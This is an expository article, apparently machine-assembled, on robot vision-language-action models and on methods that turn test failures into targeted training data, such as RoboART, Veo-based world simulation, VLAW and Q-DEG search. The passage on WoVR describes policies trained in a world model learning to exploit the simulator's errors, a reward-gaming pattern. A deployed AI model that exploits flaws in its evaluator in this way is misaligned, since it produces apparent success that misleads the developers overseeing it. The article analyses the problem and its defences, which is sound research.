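# How evaluation failures in robot foundation models feed back into targeted data generation and post-training

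## Robot foundation models and the path from a failed test to new training data

A robot foundation model is a large neural network that developers train on broad data and then adapt to control many robots or perform many tasks. Earlier robot software mostly served one machine doing one job. A foundation model turns an ordinary instruction and the view from the robot's cameras into movements, and a single model can control robots with quite different bodies. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes one model that controls a two-armed tabletop robot, a pair of Franka arms and a humanoid, without extra training for any of them. These models still fail, often in situations their developers did not foresee. A failed test can show what the training lacked, and developers can then build new training data around the failure.

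Suppose a robot arm has learned to pick up a cup from a kitchen table and stand it on a tray. Every table in its training data was about 75 centimetres high. In a new kitchen, the table is ten centimetres lower. The gripper closes near the cup's rim instead of around its middle, and the cup slips out halfway to the tray and breaks.

### What a VLA model takes in and puts out

Most robot foundation models today are vision-language-action (VLA) models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), the model card of a VLA that runs on the robot's own computer, lists the inputs as text, images and the robot's numerical readings of its own body. The output is robot actions, also expressed as numbers. The number of values in an action depends on the robot's body. *Towards Backdoor-Based Ownership Verification for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) gives seven per step for the simulated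 single arm used in many experiments. Usually three of them shift the hand, three rotate it and one opens or closes the gripper.

In robotics, a policy is the function that picks the next action from the current observation. A rollout is one full attempt at a task, and the success rate is the share of rollouts that succeed.

A VLA usually combines a vision-language model, trained on images and text from the internet, with an action module that turns the model's internal features into movement. The vision-language model can already recognise a cup and interpret an instruction. Shanghai AI Laboratory's monograph *Physical AI* (2026) traces how methods for generating actions developed. RT-1, an early Google model, divided the range of each action number into 256 bins and produced the bins as tokens, much as a language model produces words. π0, from Physical Intelligence, adds a 300-million-parameter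 action module to a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model. The module starts from random numbers and refines them over several passes into a short sequence of continuous actions. Models with openly available weights still have only about 1 to 7 billion parameters, and developers now look for progress mainly in larger and more varied data.

In a hand-written controller, an engineer could correct the cup failure by editing the number that sets the table's height. Neither part of a VLA stores that height in a line of code, so the engineer has to change the weights through training or restrict the robot's movements from outside the model.

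### Pre-training, mid-training and post-training

Training moves in stages from broad data to data closer to the robot's eventual work. Pre-training uses large, mixed datasets to give the model general abilities. Mid-training is a further broad stage before post-training. *Parallels Between VLA Model Post-Training and Human Motor Learning* (Xiang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) defines post-training as adapting the pretrained model to a given robot, setting and set of tasks with a much smaller, specialised dataset. The researchers prefer this term to "fine-tuning" because it also covers aims other than task skill, such as safety.

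In *EgoScale*, Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026) used all three stages to train a robot with many-jointed hands. They pretrained on 20,854 hours of video from cameras that people wore while working with their hands, with wrist and finger movements recovered from the footage. For mid-training, they used matching cameras to record people and the robot doing the same 344 kinds of tabletop task, which produced about 50 hours of human data and 4 hours of robot data. For post-training, they used 100 robot demonstrations for most of the final tasks.

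Researchers define pre-training and mid-training differently. *A Survey on Efficient Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) uses "pre-training" for whatever training first gives a vision-language model the ability to act. Du, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *EmbodiedMidtrain*, put mid-training before that point. They continue training the vision-language model on images and text chosen for their similarity to robot data, and only then teach it actions. In *$R^3$* (2026), mid-training is a warm-up on worked examples of reasoning before reinforcement learning. In both uses, mid-training falls between a broad stage and a narrower one.

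The cup failure would normally call for post-training, since it concerns one robot and one task. If the model misjudged heights on every robot and in every task, fixing the error in mid-training would make more sense.

### Behaviour cloning and compounding error

The basic method of post-training is behaviour cloning. A person steers the robot through the task by remote control while a computer records the camera images and the action at every step. Training then adjusts the network to assign high probability to the recorded actions, given the images and the instruction. The objective measures how closely the network matches the demonstrator at each step, but not whether the robot completes the task.

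Demonstrations mostly cover states that a competent person reaches. If the gripper closes too near the rim of a cup, for example, the cup hangs at a slant. No demonstration contains a slanted cup, so the network has little basis for choosing its next action. The arm swings towards a tray at its usual speed, the slant gets worse, and the images that follow are even less like the training data.

*Physical AI* gives the formal version, a bound that Ross and Bagnell published in 2010. Suppose a task has T steps, each step adds a loss of at most 1, and the policy errs with probability ε at each step as long as it stays in states that the demonstrator visits. Its expected loss can then exceed the demonstrator's by an amount of order T²ε. The bound grows with the square of T because a longer task has both more chances for a first mistake and more steps that the mistake can affect. If ε is one in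 a thousand and the task has 100 steps, about one rollout in ten contains a mistake. If that mistake ruins every later step, 50 on average, the expected loss is about 5 steps per rollout. With 200 steps, it is close to 20.

An older remedy, Dataset Aggregation (DAgger), contains much of the idea behind learning from failures. The developer runs the policy, has an expert supply the right action for the states it reaches, and adds these examples to the training set before the next round. Under the assumptions of DAgger's analysis, the policy's extra cost over the expert's grows in proportion to the number of steps, T, instead of T², multiplied by a constant that measures how much one wrong action adds to the expert's remaining cost. The constant is small if a wrong action only tilts a cup, because the expert can set it down and grip it again, but large if the cup breaks, because no later action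 helps. On real robots, the expert is usually a person who takes over the controls, because people find it hard to name the right action when they are not steering the robot.

Reinforcement learning lets the policy act, scores the outcome with a reward, and changes the weights to make actions with better outcomes more likely. It can therefore improve on the demonstrations, but every trial on a real robot takes time and wears the machine, and a badly chosen reward can favour unwanted behaviour.

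### LIBERO and its near-perfect scores

Many experiments on VLA models use LIBERO, a benchmark of 130 simulated manipulation tasks for a Franka arm, each with a written instruction and 50 demonstrations (*How Much of Your VLA Is kNN*, 2026). Most researchers test on 40 of these tasks, in four suites of ten. *DIVA* (2026) describes what each suite varies. LIBERO-Spatial keeps the objects and the goal largely fixed and changes the spatial relation that identifies the target. For example, the arm must pick up the right one of two identical bowls. LIBERO-Object changes the object to be moved. LIBERO-Goal keeps the scene the same and changes the desired result. LIBERO-Long requires several manipulations in sequence.

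The table gives success rates in per cent. The first four rows come from the comparison in *Beyond Which* (2026), and the last from *FocusVLA* (2026).

| Model | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA (2024) | 84.7 | 88.4 | 79.2 | 53.7 | 76.5 |
| π0 (2025) | 96.8 | 98.8 | 95.8 | 85.2 | 94.2 |
| π0.5 (2025) | 98.8 | 98.2 | 98.0 | 92.4 | 96.9 |
| X-VLA (2026) | 98.2 | 98.6 | 97.8 | 97.6 | 98.1 |
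| FocusVLA (2026) | 99.6 | 100.0 | 98.8 | 96.2 | 98.7 |

Even an average this high can hide a weak result on a single task. FocusVLA succeeds in only 84 per cent of rollouts on one of the ten long tasks. A larger problem is that developers commonly train on the LIBERO demonstrations and then test on the same tasks, from a fixed set of starting positions. *How Much of Your VLA Is kNN* concludes that further gains near the maximum score are hard to interpret as better generalisation. The cup robot could score close to 100 per cent on such a test if no starting position lowered the table. Researchers who want to find failures therefore alter the default tasks or use different ones.

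### Why robot data are expensive

Robot developers cannot easily respond to a failure by collecting more data of every kind. That approach long worked for language models because people had already written the text, but nobody had recorded robot actions on a similar scale. Each hour of demonstrations occupies a robot and an operator, and someone has to reset the scene after every attempt, for example by putting a cup back on the table. *Physical AI* cites an estimate by the roboticist Ken Goldberg that the largest remote-control datasets amount to about a year of robot experience, whereas a person would need some 100,000 years to read and view the material used to train a vision-language model. For DROID, one of the larger academic collections, 50 people at 13 institutions spent a year recording 76,000 attempts.

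Simulation produces training data much faster than real robots can. NVIDIA generated 780,000 simulated attempts in 11 hours for GR00T N1, its model for humanoid robots. However, the quality of simulated data is limited by the accuracy of the simulator's physics, and these data have worked best for tasks where geometry determines the outcome, such as simple pick-and-place. Whether a cup slips between two fingers depends on friction, which simulators only approximate.

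So developers have to choose what to collect. *Physical AI* recommends the option with the highest ratio of expected performance gain on conditions outside the training data to the cost of collecting the new data and learning from it. Fifty more demonstrations at a 75-centimetre table would probably teach the cup robot little, while fifty at lower tables would cost about the same and address a known weakness. Developers can't compute the expected gain exactly before training, but an observed failure is some evidence of where it might be large.

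### Five steps from failure to repair

Repairing a failure takes five steps: finding it, identifying its cause, creating data or a constraint based on that cause, training the model, and retesting it.

**Finding the failure.** Developers may learn of a failure only when the robot breaks the cup in a customer's kitchen, but they would rather find it earlier through testing. One method is red-teaming, a deliberate search for inputs or scenes in which the model fails or acts unsafely. Another is a diagnostic benchmark, which varies one factor at a time. For the cup, testing table heights from 55 to 85 centimetres would show where the success rate begins to fall. Much of this testing happens in simulation. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* reports running over 90 per cent of test episodes there, after matching the simulated scenes to the real ones, though real robots were still needed to establish the model's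 quality. Some researchers replace the simulator with a world model, a learned model that predicts what the robot's cameras would show after its actions.

A low success rate at 65 centimetres could have several causes. *Physical AI* sorts the mismatches between simulation and reality into four kinds, which also make a reasonable checklist here. The dynamics may differ, if the arm sags when it reaches low. The observations may be wrong, if a badly calibrated camera misjudges the cup's position. The training data may not include low tables. Or the success test may be wrong, and may have been counting loose grips as good ones. Each cause needs a different fix, and new demonstrations would not correct a badly calibrated camera. Suppose that the camera and the arm are working properly, and that low tables are missing from the data.

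**Making something from it.** A failure can yield three products, and they do different work.

- *New task variants* put the robot in scenes like the one where it failed. Operators demonstrate the cup task at many heights, and also show how to set down a badly gripped cup and take hold again. The aim is a higher success rate.
- *A safety constraint* is a rule or a limit on harm that holds whether or not the task succeeds, for instance that the arm must not carry a cup above a person's hands unless a sensor registers a firm grip. The rule can enter training, or a separate controller can enforce it. Google DeepMind recommends such layers around its own model.
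- *Corrected confidence* leaves the movements alone. If the model reports a 95 per cent chance of success at a low table and succeeds half the time, developers can improve its calibration, the agreement between stated probability and actual success, so that the robot asks for help instead of lifting the cup.

**Training.** The obvious course, training on the new demonstrations alone, carries a risk. The same weights serve every task, so changes that help at low tables can damage the grasp at ordinary ones, or the robot's ability to open a drawer. Researchers call this loss of earlier abilities forgetting. A common form of objective, which *Physical AI* sets out, adds two terms to the loss on the new task:

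L = L(new) + λ₁ L(retain) + λ₂ L(change)

The second term penalises worse performance on earlier tasks, and the third penalises large changes to the weights. The factors λ₁ and λ₂ set how strongly training favours keeping old abilities over learning new ones. In practice developers often mix old demonstrations into the new training set, or train the updated model to match the previous model's outputs on old tasks. Both methods leave the model less free to fit the new data.

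**Retesting.** The repaired policy needs a held-out test set of cases that played no part in training or in any decision about it. If the policy succeeds at the table where the cup broke, it may only have memorised that kitchen. The test should include other low tables, cups and rooms, with the old policy running under the same conditions for comparison. It should also include the ordinary 75-centimetre table and the drawer, because the policy may have lost earlier skills while learning to handle low tables.

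## Predicting failures from edited images and generated video

A developer can test how the cup robot copes with low tables by lowering a table and running twenty rollouts. Every other change that might matter, such as a coloured lamp, a new tablecloth or a person leaning over the table, needs its own scene and another twenty rollouts, and some scenes are too dangerous to stage. In *Predictive Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tried to predict such failures without running the robot in the changed conditions.

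In their opening example, a policy had learned to grasp objects from more than 3,000 demonstrations, with the objects in many positions on the table. Changing the table height by a few centimetres cut its success rate from about 65 per cent to about 10 per cent, while a person standing nearby made almost no difference. An engineer might have expected the person to cause more trouble than the change in height.

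### How RoboART edits the robot's photographs

RoboART (robotics automated red teaming) starts with photographs that the robot's cameras took at the beginning of ordinary episodes. The developer lists the changes to test, and Imagen 3, an image-editing model, makes each change from a written instruction. One instruction is to add a large black bin at the edge of the table mat without covering any of the objects. Imagen 3 edits the overhead and wrist photographs separately.

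Editing models sometimes miss part of an instruction or change parts of the image they should have left alone. RoboART therefore produces four versions of every photograph and passes them, with the original, to a vision-language critic, which picks the version that best matches the instruction. If the critic rejects all four, RoboART excludes the photograph from the test. Majumdar and colleagues gave the critic a shortened instruction because the full one made it reject many acceptable edits.

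Some edits differ substantially from the real changes they are meant to reproduce. The lighting edits tint the scene but leave the shadows unchanged, and a bin may have a different shape in the overhead view than in the wrist view. To imitate a change in table height, the researchers had the model recolour the mat and then zoomed in on the table.

### From an edited photograph to a predicted success rate

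Before a policy chooses an action, it turns the observation into a long list of numbers, called an embedding. RoboART compares the embedding of an edited photograph with the embeddings of ordinary training photographs. If φ(o) is the embedding of observation o, the cosine distance between o and a training photograph oᵢ is

d(o, oᵢ) = 1 − φ(o)·φ(oᵢ) / (‖φ(o)‖ ‖φ(oᵢ)‖)

The distance is 0 when the two embeddings point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles. The anomaly score s(o) is the mean distance from o to its k nearest training photographs.

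The same edit can produce different scores for different policies because each policy has its own embedding. If a network has learned to ignore the tablecloth, swapping in a red one barely changes the embedding, so the score stays low.

RoboART then needs a threshold τ above which a photograph counts as anomalous. It uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets a limit on false alarms from a set of held-out examples. The developer measures the policy's success rate R in ordinary conditions on the real robot and computes the anomaly scores of n ordinary photographs that played no part in training. The threshold is

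τ = the ⌈(n + 1)R⌉-th smallest of the n scores

where the brackets mean rounding up. Take 100 validation photographs and a success rate of 65 per cent. Then 101 × 0.65 is 65.65, which rounds up to 66, so τ is the 66th smallest score and 34 of the 100 photographs lie above it. A new ordinary photograph is equally likely to fall into any of the 101 places in the ranking, and 35 of those places lie above the 66th score. Its chance of exceeding the threshold is therefore 35/101, or 34.7 per cent, just inside the limit of 35. The 65th score would give 36/101, or 35.6 per cent, and break the limit.

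For each change f, the anomaly rate α(f) is the share of edited photographs that score above τ. The predicted success rate is

predicted R(f) = 1 − α(f)

If 85 of 100 photographs edited to show a given table height score above the threshold τ, RoboART predicts that the policy will succeed in 15 per cent of rollouts at that height.

The statistical guarantee covers only false alarms on ordinary photographs. Conformal prediction does not establish that unusual photographs predict failures, which Majumdar and colleagues present as a hypothesis to test. RoboART sets the threshold so that about 35 per cent of ordinary photographs count as anomalous, to match the 35 per cent of ordinary rollouts that fail, but the two groups need not overlap. For example, the policy might fail mostly on plush toys while the anomalous photographs show cans.

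Any error in R also carries over to the threshold. The researchers measured R at 65 per cent in 30 trials, with a standard error of about 9 percentage points. If the true rate is lower, RoboART will overestimate performance in every condition.

### Twelve conditions on a real robot arm

Majumdar and colleagues tested RoboART on two diffusion policies, which refine random numbers into actions much as π0's action module does. Neither is a robot foundation model. Both controlled one Kuka arm in grasping tests, and an operator specified what to grasp by selecting a point in the overhead image. The hybrid policy could output either a single waypoint for a motion planner or a dense sequence of joint positions, while the plain policy could output only the dense sequence.

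The twelve conditions were red, green or blue light; a red, green or blue table surface; a black bin; a white bin; a laptop; a candle; a person close to the table; and a changed table height. The researchers ran each policy at least 20 times in every condition, for more than 500 trials in all, and compared the results with predictions from 100 edited photographs per condition. In a separate check, they applied the anomaly detector to the real first photographs from those trials instead of edited ones.

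| | Hybrid policy | Plain diffusion policy |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation, edited photographs | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Mean error, edited photographs | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| Rank correlation, real photographs | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Mean error, real photographs | 0.20 | 0.21 |

The rank correlation is 1 if the predictions put the twelve conditions in exactly the right order. RoboART correctly predicted that the hybrid policy would perform fairly well with a person or extra objects, less well with coloured light and surfaces, and worst with a new table height. That order is enough to decide where to collect data first.

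The predicted success rates are less reliable. An average error of 0.19 over twelve conditions must include real prediction error, because sampling noise in 20 trials produces a mean error of at most about 0.09. Majumdar and colleagues describe an error of 0.19 as roughly within the noise of 20 trials, which is fair for a single condition but not for the average. The hybrid policy's error of 0.10 could be nearly all noise.

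Using real photographs instead of edited images did not reduce the error, which suggests that poor edits were not its main cause. The comparison is rough because it used only about 20 real photographs per condition and needed a manual correction. For the plain policy, the usual threshold marked most of the real photographs as anomalous, so the researchers recalculated it as if the policy succeeded 80 per cent of the time in ordinary conditions instead of 65. With their 70 validation photographs, this moved the threshold from the 47th to the 57th smallest score. A developer using RoboART to avoid hardware tests would have little basis for this correction, because they would lack the hardware results that the researchers had for comparison.

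The accuracy also depends on k and on the number of training photographs in the comparison. The main results use k = 5 and 3,000 photographs for the hybrid policy, and k = 10 and 500 photographs for the plain one. The hybrid policy's rank correlation falls to 0.49 with k = 10 and 200 photographs, and the plain policy's falls to 0.17 with k = 250 and 2,000 photographs. All other tested settings gave correlations between 0.5 and 0.8.

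### Training the hybrid policy on its worst conditions

Only the hybrid policy received further training. RoboART had predicted that this policy's success rates would be lowest under blue light, at the changed table height and on the blue table surface. Majumdar and colleagues collected about 100 demonstrations, or roughly an hour of data, in each of these conditions. They then continued training on batches of 80 per cent old and 20 per cent new data. The learning rate was a twentieth of the original, which reduces the risk of forgetting.

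Success rates rose by a factor of 2 to 7 in the three conditions with new data. They also rose by a factor of 2 to 5 under the other coloured lights and on the other coloured surfaces, for which the researchers had collected no data, and they improved in ordinary conditions. These multiples look large partly because the starting rates were low. For example, a rise from 10 to 20 per cent is a doubling, but four in five rollouts still fail. The researchers did not retest the bins, the laptop, the candle or the person, so they could not have detected forgetting there.

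The main weakness is that neither the main text nor the appendices report a policy trained on 300 demonstrations from randomly chosen conditions. The experiment therefore cannot separate the benefit of choosing the worst conditions from the benefit of 300 more demonstrations with greater visual variety. The gains under red and green light strengthen this doubt, because if blue-light data help with other colours, a random choice of colours might have worked about as well. The prediction probably mattered most for table height. That was the only one of the twelve changes that moved the objects relative to the overhead camera, so demonstrations under coloured lamps would have taught the policy little about handling it.

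Other studies provide some evidence for targeted collection. *Robotic Data Inoculation* (2026) compares targeted and random collection directly, but it varies the noise added to the robot's movements during demonstrations. A learned policy chose noise to suit the state of the task, and the resulting data produced the best policies overall on three real-robot tasks. Random noise helped on only one of the tasks and could reduce success on another. The method in *Guiding Data Collection via Factored Scaling Curves* (2025) is closer to RoboART. It estimates how much a policy improves as data accumulate for each environmental factor, then directs collection toward the largest expected gain. Estimates based only on similarity between policy embeddings, without any robot tests, guided the choice almost as well as the full method. This makes RoboART's use of embeddings more plausible, but the comparison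 for RoboART's own repair is still missing.

### Generating whole rollouts with Veo

RoboART predicts the outcome of a rollout from its first image, but a scene that looks ordinary at the start can still end with the robot knocking over a cup. A world model can predict how the scene changes as the policy acts. Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, built one from Veo 2, Google DeepMind's text-to-video model.

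A version of Veo trained further on robot recordings takes the current camera images and a sequence of planned robot poses, then generates the images that would follow. The policy uses these images to pick its next actions, and the cycle repeats for eight seconds. Tiling all four camera views into one frame helps keep them consistent with each other.

The researchers compared eight checkpoints, or saved versions, of a robot foundation model, a VLA based on Gemini Robotics On-Device. The model controlled a two-armed ALOHA 2 robot in five tasks. They used 80 combinations of scene and instruction, with some instructions containing typos or written in another language. People watched each generated video and marked it as a success or a failure. Across the whole study, the researchers checked the predictions against more than 1,600 real rollouts.

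In ordinary scenes, the simulator ranked the eight checkpoints accurately. Predicted and real success rates also showed a strong linear correlation, but the predicted rates were too low. To measure errors in ranking, Choromanski and colleagues used the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV):

MMRV = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| × V(i, j)

Here R is the real success rate, and V(i, j) is 1 if the predictions put policies i and j in the wrong order and 0 otherwise. If one checkpoint succeeds in 80 per cent of real rollouts and another in 70 per cent, and the simulator reverses their order, the MMRV for this pair is 0.10. Reversing two policies with nearly equal real success rates adds almost nothing to the MMRV.

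The harder test used scenes unlike the training data. An image editor changed the overhead photograph, and a second version of Veo filled in the other three camera views. The edits added a coloured cloth, a small soft toy, a large soft toy or an unfamiliar object for the robot to handle. The team then rebuilt the same scenes with real objects. For the strongest checkpoint, the simulator predicted that the toys would hurt performance least, the cloth more, and the unfamiliar object most. Real rollouts largely confirmed this, with an MMRV of 0.06 and a Pearson correlation of 0.86. However, the correlation is based on only four kinds of change, and four pairs of unrelated numbers would reach 0.86 by chance about one time in fourteen. When the researchers compared five checkpoints, the predictions worked best for cloths and toys. All five checkpoints did badly with unfamiliar objects, so they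 were hard to rank on that change.

The videos also helped diagnose failures. When instructed to put a pink brush in a bowl, the policy moved towards a familiar banana. Many failures with unfamiliar objects followed this pattern, so more practice at gripping brushes would probably not address the cause. Choromanski and colleagues suggest that such observations could guide data collection, but they did not use them that way.

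The Veo team also searched for unsafe behaviour. A language model filtered generated scenes and kept those where recognising the hazard required both the image and the request, and where it was somewhat ambiguous what the robot should do. In one scene, the robot was told to quickly grab a red block near a person's hand, and the gripper touched the hand. In another, the robot closed a laptop that had scissors lying on it. The team repeated these scenes with props, and the real robot behaved the same way. The report gives examples but no rate, so it is unknown how many of the simulator's other predictions of unsafe behaviour would hold on the real robot. The study covers finding failures and some diagnosis, but the report does not describe retraining any policy on these scenes or on the other failures.

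### How far predicted failures differ from real ones

Other world models have since reached very high correlations with real results. *RoboWorld* (2026) reports a Pearson correlation of 0.989 with RoboArena, a leaderboard based on real-robot trials, across eight policies. The whole comparison took 100 GPU hours. But *BWM* (2026) compares six world models on five versions of π0.5 and reports correlations with a physics simulator ranging from 0.48 to 0.99.

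A world model's predicted success rates can correlate highly with the real ones and still be badly wrong. If it predicted exactly half of every policy's real success rate, the correlation would be 1. A developer could still use those predictions to pick the best checkpoint, but someone deciding whether the cup robot is ready for a kitchen with low tables needs the actual rate.

Video models can also predict success rates that are too low or too high. Veo's predictions were too low, and *PrimeSim* (2026) found the same tendency in an openly available video model fine-tuned on LIBERO. That model underestimated the three strongest of eight policies by 12 to 18 points compared with the LIBERO simulator, while PrimeSim's own world model stayed within 7 points for every policy. In *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026), however, both world models made the tasks easier than they were on the real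 robot. *DreamTrue* (2026) identifies one cause of overestimation. Its baseline models often generated a completed task after the gripper had missed the object, so they overestimated weak policies most. DreamTrue's world model reduced the mean error from 12.9 to 7.1 points, again compared with a simulator.

For a developer looking for failures, optimism is more harmful than pessimism, because an optimistic test misses failures, while a pessimistic one wastes effort on problems the robot does not have.

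World models learn mostly from successful demonstrations, which helps explain why they generate false successes and inflate success rates. *ProWorld* (2026) reports that adding simulated failures to the training data reduced both problems. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) also models failures, and its predictions reached a correlation of 0.983 with real results over six policies and 540 evaluations. This test was easier than RoboWorld's because the world model received the actions that each policy had already taken on the real robot, including its reactions when something slipped. In RoboWorld, the policy had to choose each action from generated images. A small error in one image could change the next action, and the images and actions could then drift further from reality, much as a cloned policy drifts from its demonstrations.

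A world model can predict a robot's success rate correctly and still predict the wrong failures. Suppose both have 40 failures in 100 rollouts, but the robot's are at low tables and the world model's are at high ones. Training on demonstrations at high tables would not fix the robot's failures. A developer who wants to train on predicted failures therefore has to compare predicted and real outcomes for individual rollouts, which correlations between success rates don't do.

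### VLAW: training on generated rollouts

Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *VLAW*, did compare individual outcomes, because they wanted to use generated video as training data. They used π0.5 and Ctrl-World, a world model trained on the DROID recordings. The five real-robot tasks were stacking blocks, erasing marks from a whiteboard, opening a book, scooping snacks into a bowl and drawing a circle. All depend on contact, which video models handle poorly.

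For the comparison, they used the world model to replay the actions from 50 recorded clips of the robot interacting with an object, 30 of them successes and 20 failures. A version fine-tuned only on expert demonstrations generated a success for 11 of the 20 failures. After further training on the policy's own rollouts, which included many failures, it did so for only 1. However, it also generated failures for 4 of the 30 real successes, up from 2. The paper does not say whether the world model's training data included these clips.

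The full method improves the policy and the world model in turn. Each round has five steps:

1. The robot attempts each kind of task 50 times, and the researchers label every attempt as a success or a failure.
2. They train the world model on these attempts, mixed with the original DROID data so that it does not overfit to a few hundred rollouts.
3. The policy acts inside the updated world model and produces 500 generated rollouts per task.
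4. A vision-language model that judges videos, the reward model, selects the generated rollouts that appear to succeed.
5. The policy trains on the successful rollouts, both real and generated.

The failed rollouts make the world model more accurate and supply starting points for generated attempts, but they never serve as examples for the policy. In one real rollout, the robot failed to pick up the scoop. Starting from the same first image, the world model generated many more attempts, some of them successful. Training on the successful ones shows the policy how to succeed in a situation where it had failed.

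The method depends heavily on the reward model. When Guo and colleagues prompted it for a yes-or-no answer on a sample of 40 rollouts, it labeled 8 of the 18 failures as successes. They therefore kept a rollout only if the reward model assigned a probability above 0.8 to "yes", which substantially reduced false successes.

The baseline for VLAW was filtered behaviour cloning, which trains on successful real rollouts and uses no world model. Both methods had the same number of real rollouts. The table shows percentage success rates on real robots over 50 trials per task.

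| Method | Stacking | Erasing | Book | Scooping | Drawing | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 62 | 46 | 56 | 44 | 22 | 46.0 |
| Filtered cloning, round 1 | 80 | 62 | 72 | 64 | 46 | 64.8 |
| Filtered cloning, round 2 | 88 | 76 | 82 | 74 | 56 | 75.2 |
| VLAW, round 1 | 80 | 72 | 80 | 72 | 68 | 74.4 |
| VLAW, round 2 | 92 | 86 | 86 | 92 | 78 | 86.8 |

The mean success rate rose by 40.8 points over two rounds, although the figure in the paper's abstract is 39.2. Most of the gain came from practice on the real robot, since filtered cloning gained 29.2 points without any generated video. The generated rollouts account for the other 11.6 points, a difference too large to attribute to chance over 250 trials per method. The evidence is weaker for individual tasks, and the four-point lead on opening a book is a difference of two trials.

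In the table, one round of VLAW did about as well as two rounds of filtered cloning, so the generated data replaced roughly 50 real attempts per task, though not all the real data. On the drawing task, performance fell when Guo and colleagues left the real rollouts out of the policy's training, and it also fell when they halved the number of generated ones. All the tests used the same five kinds of task that had supplied the training rollouts, so the gains may not extend to other kinds of task.

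### When the test and the training data share an error

If a world model wrongly shows cups staying in the gripper when held by the rim, a policy trained on its videos will learn to grip cups that way. These grips will also succeed if the developer tests the policy in the same world model, so the error will show up only when a real robot drops a cup.

Training can make this worse. *WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) explains that reinforcement learning rewards any action that leads to apparent success, including actions that succeed only because the world model is wrong. As the policy changes, it also takes actions unlike those in the world model's training data, so the model's predictions become less reliable. VLAW is less exposed to the first problem because it copies successful rollouts instead of searching directly for a higher reward, but it still copies false successes that the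 reward model accepts.

Jiang and colleagues reduce the problem in two ways. They start some generated rollouts close to the decisive contact, often from a state in which the policy had failed, so that fewer generated images come before it. Partway through training, they also collect new rollouts with the changed policy to update the world model. They tested the policy in LIBERO, a simulator separate from the world model. With 2,500 simulator rollouts per suite, a weak starting policy's success rate rose from 40.5 to 69.5 per cent. Reinforcement learning directly on the same number of rollouts reached 44.6 per cent, and WMPO, an earlier world-model method, reached 50.9. If the policy had mainly learned to exploit errors in the world model, most of that gain should have disappeared in LIBERO.

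The same reasoning supports VLAW's main result, because its final success rates come from a real robot, where a shared error would lower the score. RoboART's repair is even safer because both the new demonstrations and the retest were real. In *World-VLA-Loop* (2026), the improvement curves for the real-robot tasks come from inside the world model, but the final results come from 30 physical rollouts, and only those rollouts can show that a repair worked.

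The objection is stronger when developers cite a high correlation as a reason to skip the real test. *WoVR+* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.97 between generated and real success rates over six task-policy pairs, but it measured this before any reinforcement learning in the world model. The correlation may not hold for a policy that has since been trained to succeed in that model. The paper also found that training on generated rollouts raised the success rate from 71 to 91 per cent when the scene started from fixed positions, but only from 72.7 to 76.6 per cent when the positions varied. A developer who tested only the fixed positions would have greatly overestimated the improvement.

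A second model can catch some of the errors. *HaWMPO* (2026) trains one on comparisons between generated and recorded sequences to score the reliability of each eight-frame piece of generated video. Unlike a success detector alone, this model can give a realistic failure a good score and an impossible success a bad one. But it also learns from recorded camera images, so if those recordings never show a cup slipping from a rim grip, the world model and the scoring model may both miss the problem.

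### Mass, friction and other hidden factors

Majumdar and colleagues acknowledge that RoboART cannot find failures caused by changes that don't show in the image. For example, a cup filled with sand can look exactly like an empty one from outside. The photograph and its anomaly score are then the same, so RoboART predicts the ordinary success rate however heavy the cup is.

Generated video has a similar limit. When the gripper lifts the cup, the world model tends to show what similar-looking cups did in its training data, and editing the first image cannot specify that this cup weighs 600 grams. Real rollouts help a little because a heavy cup may visibly tilt or slide, and a world model trained on these rollouts, as in VLAW, can learn from that. But it learns only about objects the robot handled, and two cups that look alike still give it the same starting image.

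Developers who want to vary mass or friction deliberately need a physics simulator, where both are numbers that a search procedure can change. Majumdar and colleagues recommend simulation for these hidden factors but warn that simulated camera images usually differ a great deal from real ones.

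## Searching a simulator for scenes that make a robot fail

A search program runs the robot in one scene in a physics simulator and uses the outcome to choose the next. This saves the developer from listing suspected causes of failure in advance, which RoboART requires. The simplest search makes the scene harder until the robot fails, but it tends to return many scenes that expose the same weakness. It also moves towards scenes where no robot could succeed, such as one with the cup out of reach.

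Zhao, Chen and colleagues designed a search called Q-DEG to avoid both faults, then trained VLA models on the scenes it found (*Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation*, 2026). Q-DEG changes the scene and keeps the instruction, unlike an earlier search by the same group, which changes the instruction (Srikanth, Liang and colleagues, *Red-Teaming Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Prompt Generation*, 2026).

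### Scoring a scene from four attempts

Q-DEG describes each scene with 25 numbers. It targets small shifts in features such as object positions, lighting, textures and camera poses, which often make VLA models fail. The simulated experiments use the ten tasks of LIBERO-Spatial, where the instruction identifies a bowl by its position. If the instruction asks for the bowl next to the plate and the search has moved that bowl to the far edge of the table, the robot cannot follow the instruction, and its failure is not evidence of a flaw in the model. Q-DEG therefore repairs any scene that no longer matches its instruction before running the robot in it.

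The policy then attempts the task four times. If s attempts succeed, the scene's score is

F = 1 − s/4 when s is at least 1

F = 0 when s = 0

With four successes, F is 1 − 4/4 = 0, because the scene exposes no weakness. With one success, F is 0.75, the highest score a scene can get. With no successes, the failure rate would be 1, but the second line sets F to 0. A scene where the model always fails may be impossible to complete, and it provides no successful attempt for the model to learn from. Zhao and colleagues call the scenes with one, two or three successes "feasibly adversarial".

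Four attempts give only a rough estimate of the robot's success rate in a scene. If the true rate is 10 per cent, the robot will fail all four attempts with probability 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, so Q-DEG discards about two-thirds of such scenes as if they were impossible. At a true rate of 25 per cent, it still discards almost a third. Running each scene more often would reduce this error, but the same budget would then cover fewer scenes.

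### Rewarding new kinds of failure

Quality-diversity search looks for many good solutions that differ from one another and keeps them in an archive divided into cells, one for each kind of solution. Q-DEG sorts scenes by the policy's internal activations, much as RoboART uses the policy's embedding of a photograph to measure how unusual the photograph is. If the policy processes a red tablecloth and a green one in nearly the same way, the two scenes fall into the same cell, even if they look different to a person.

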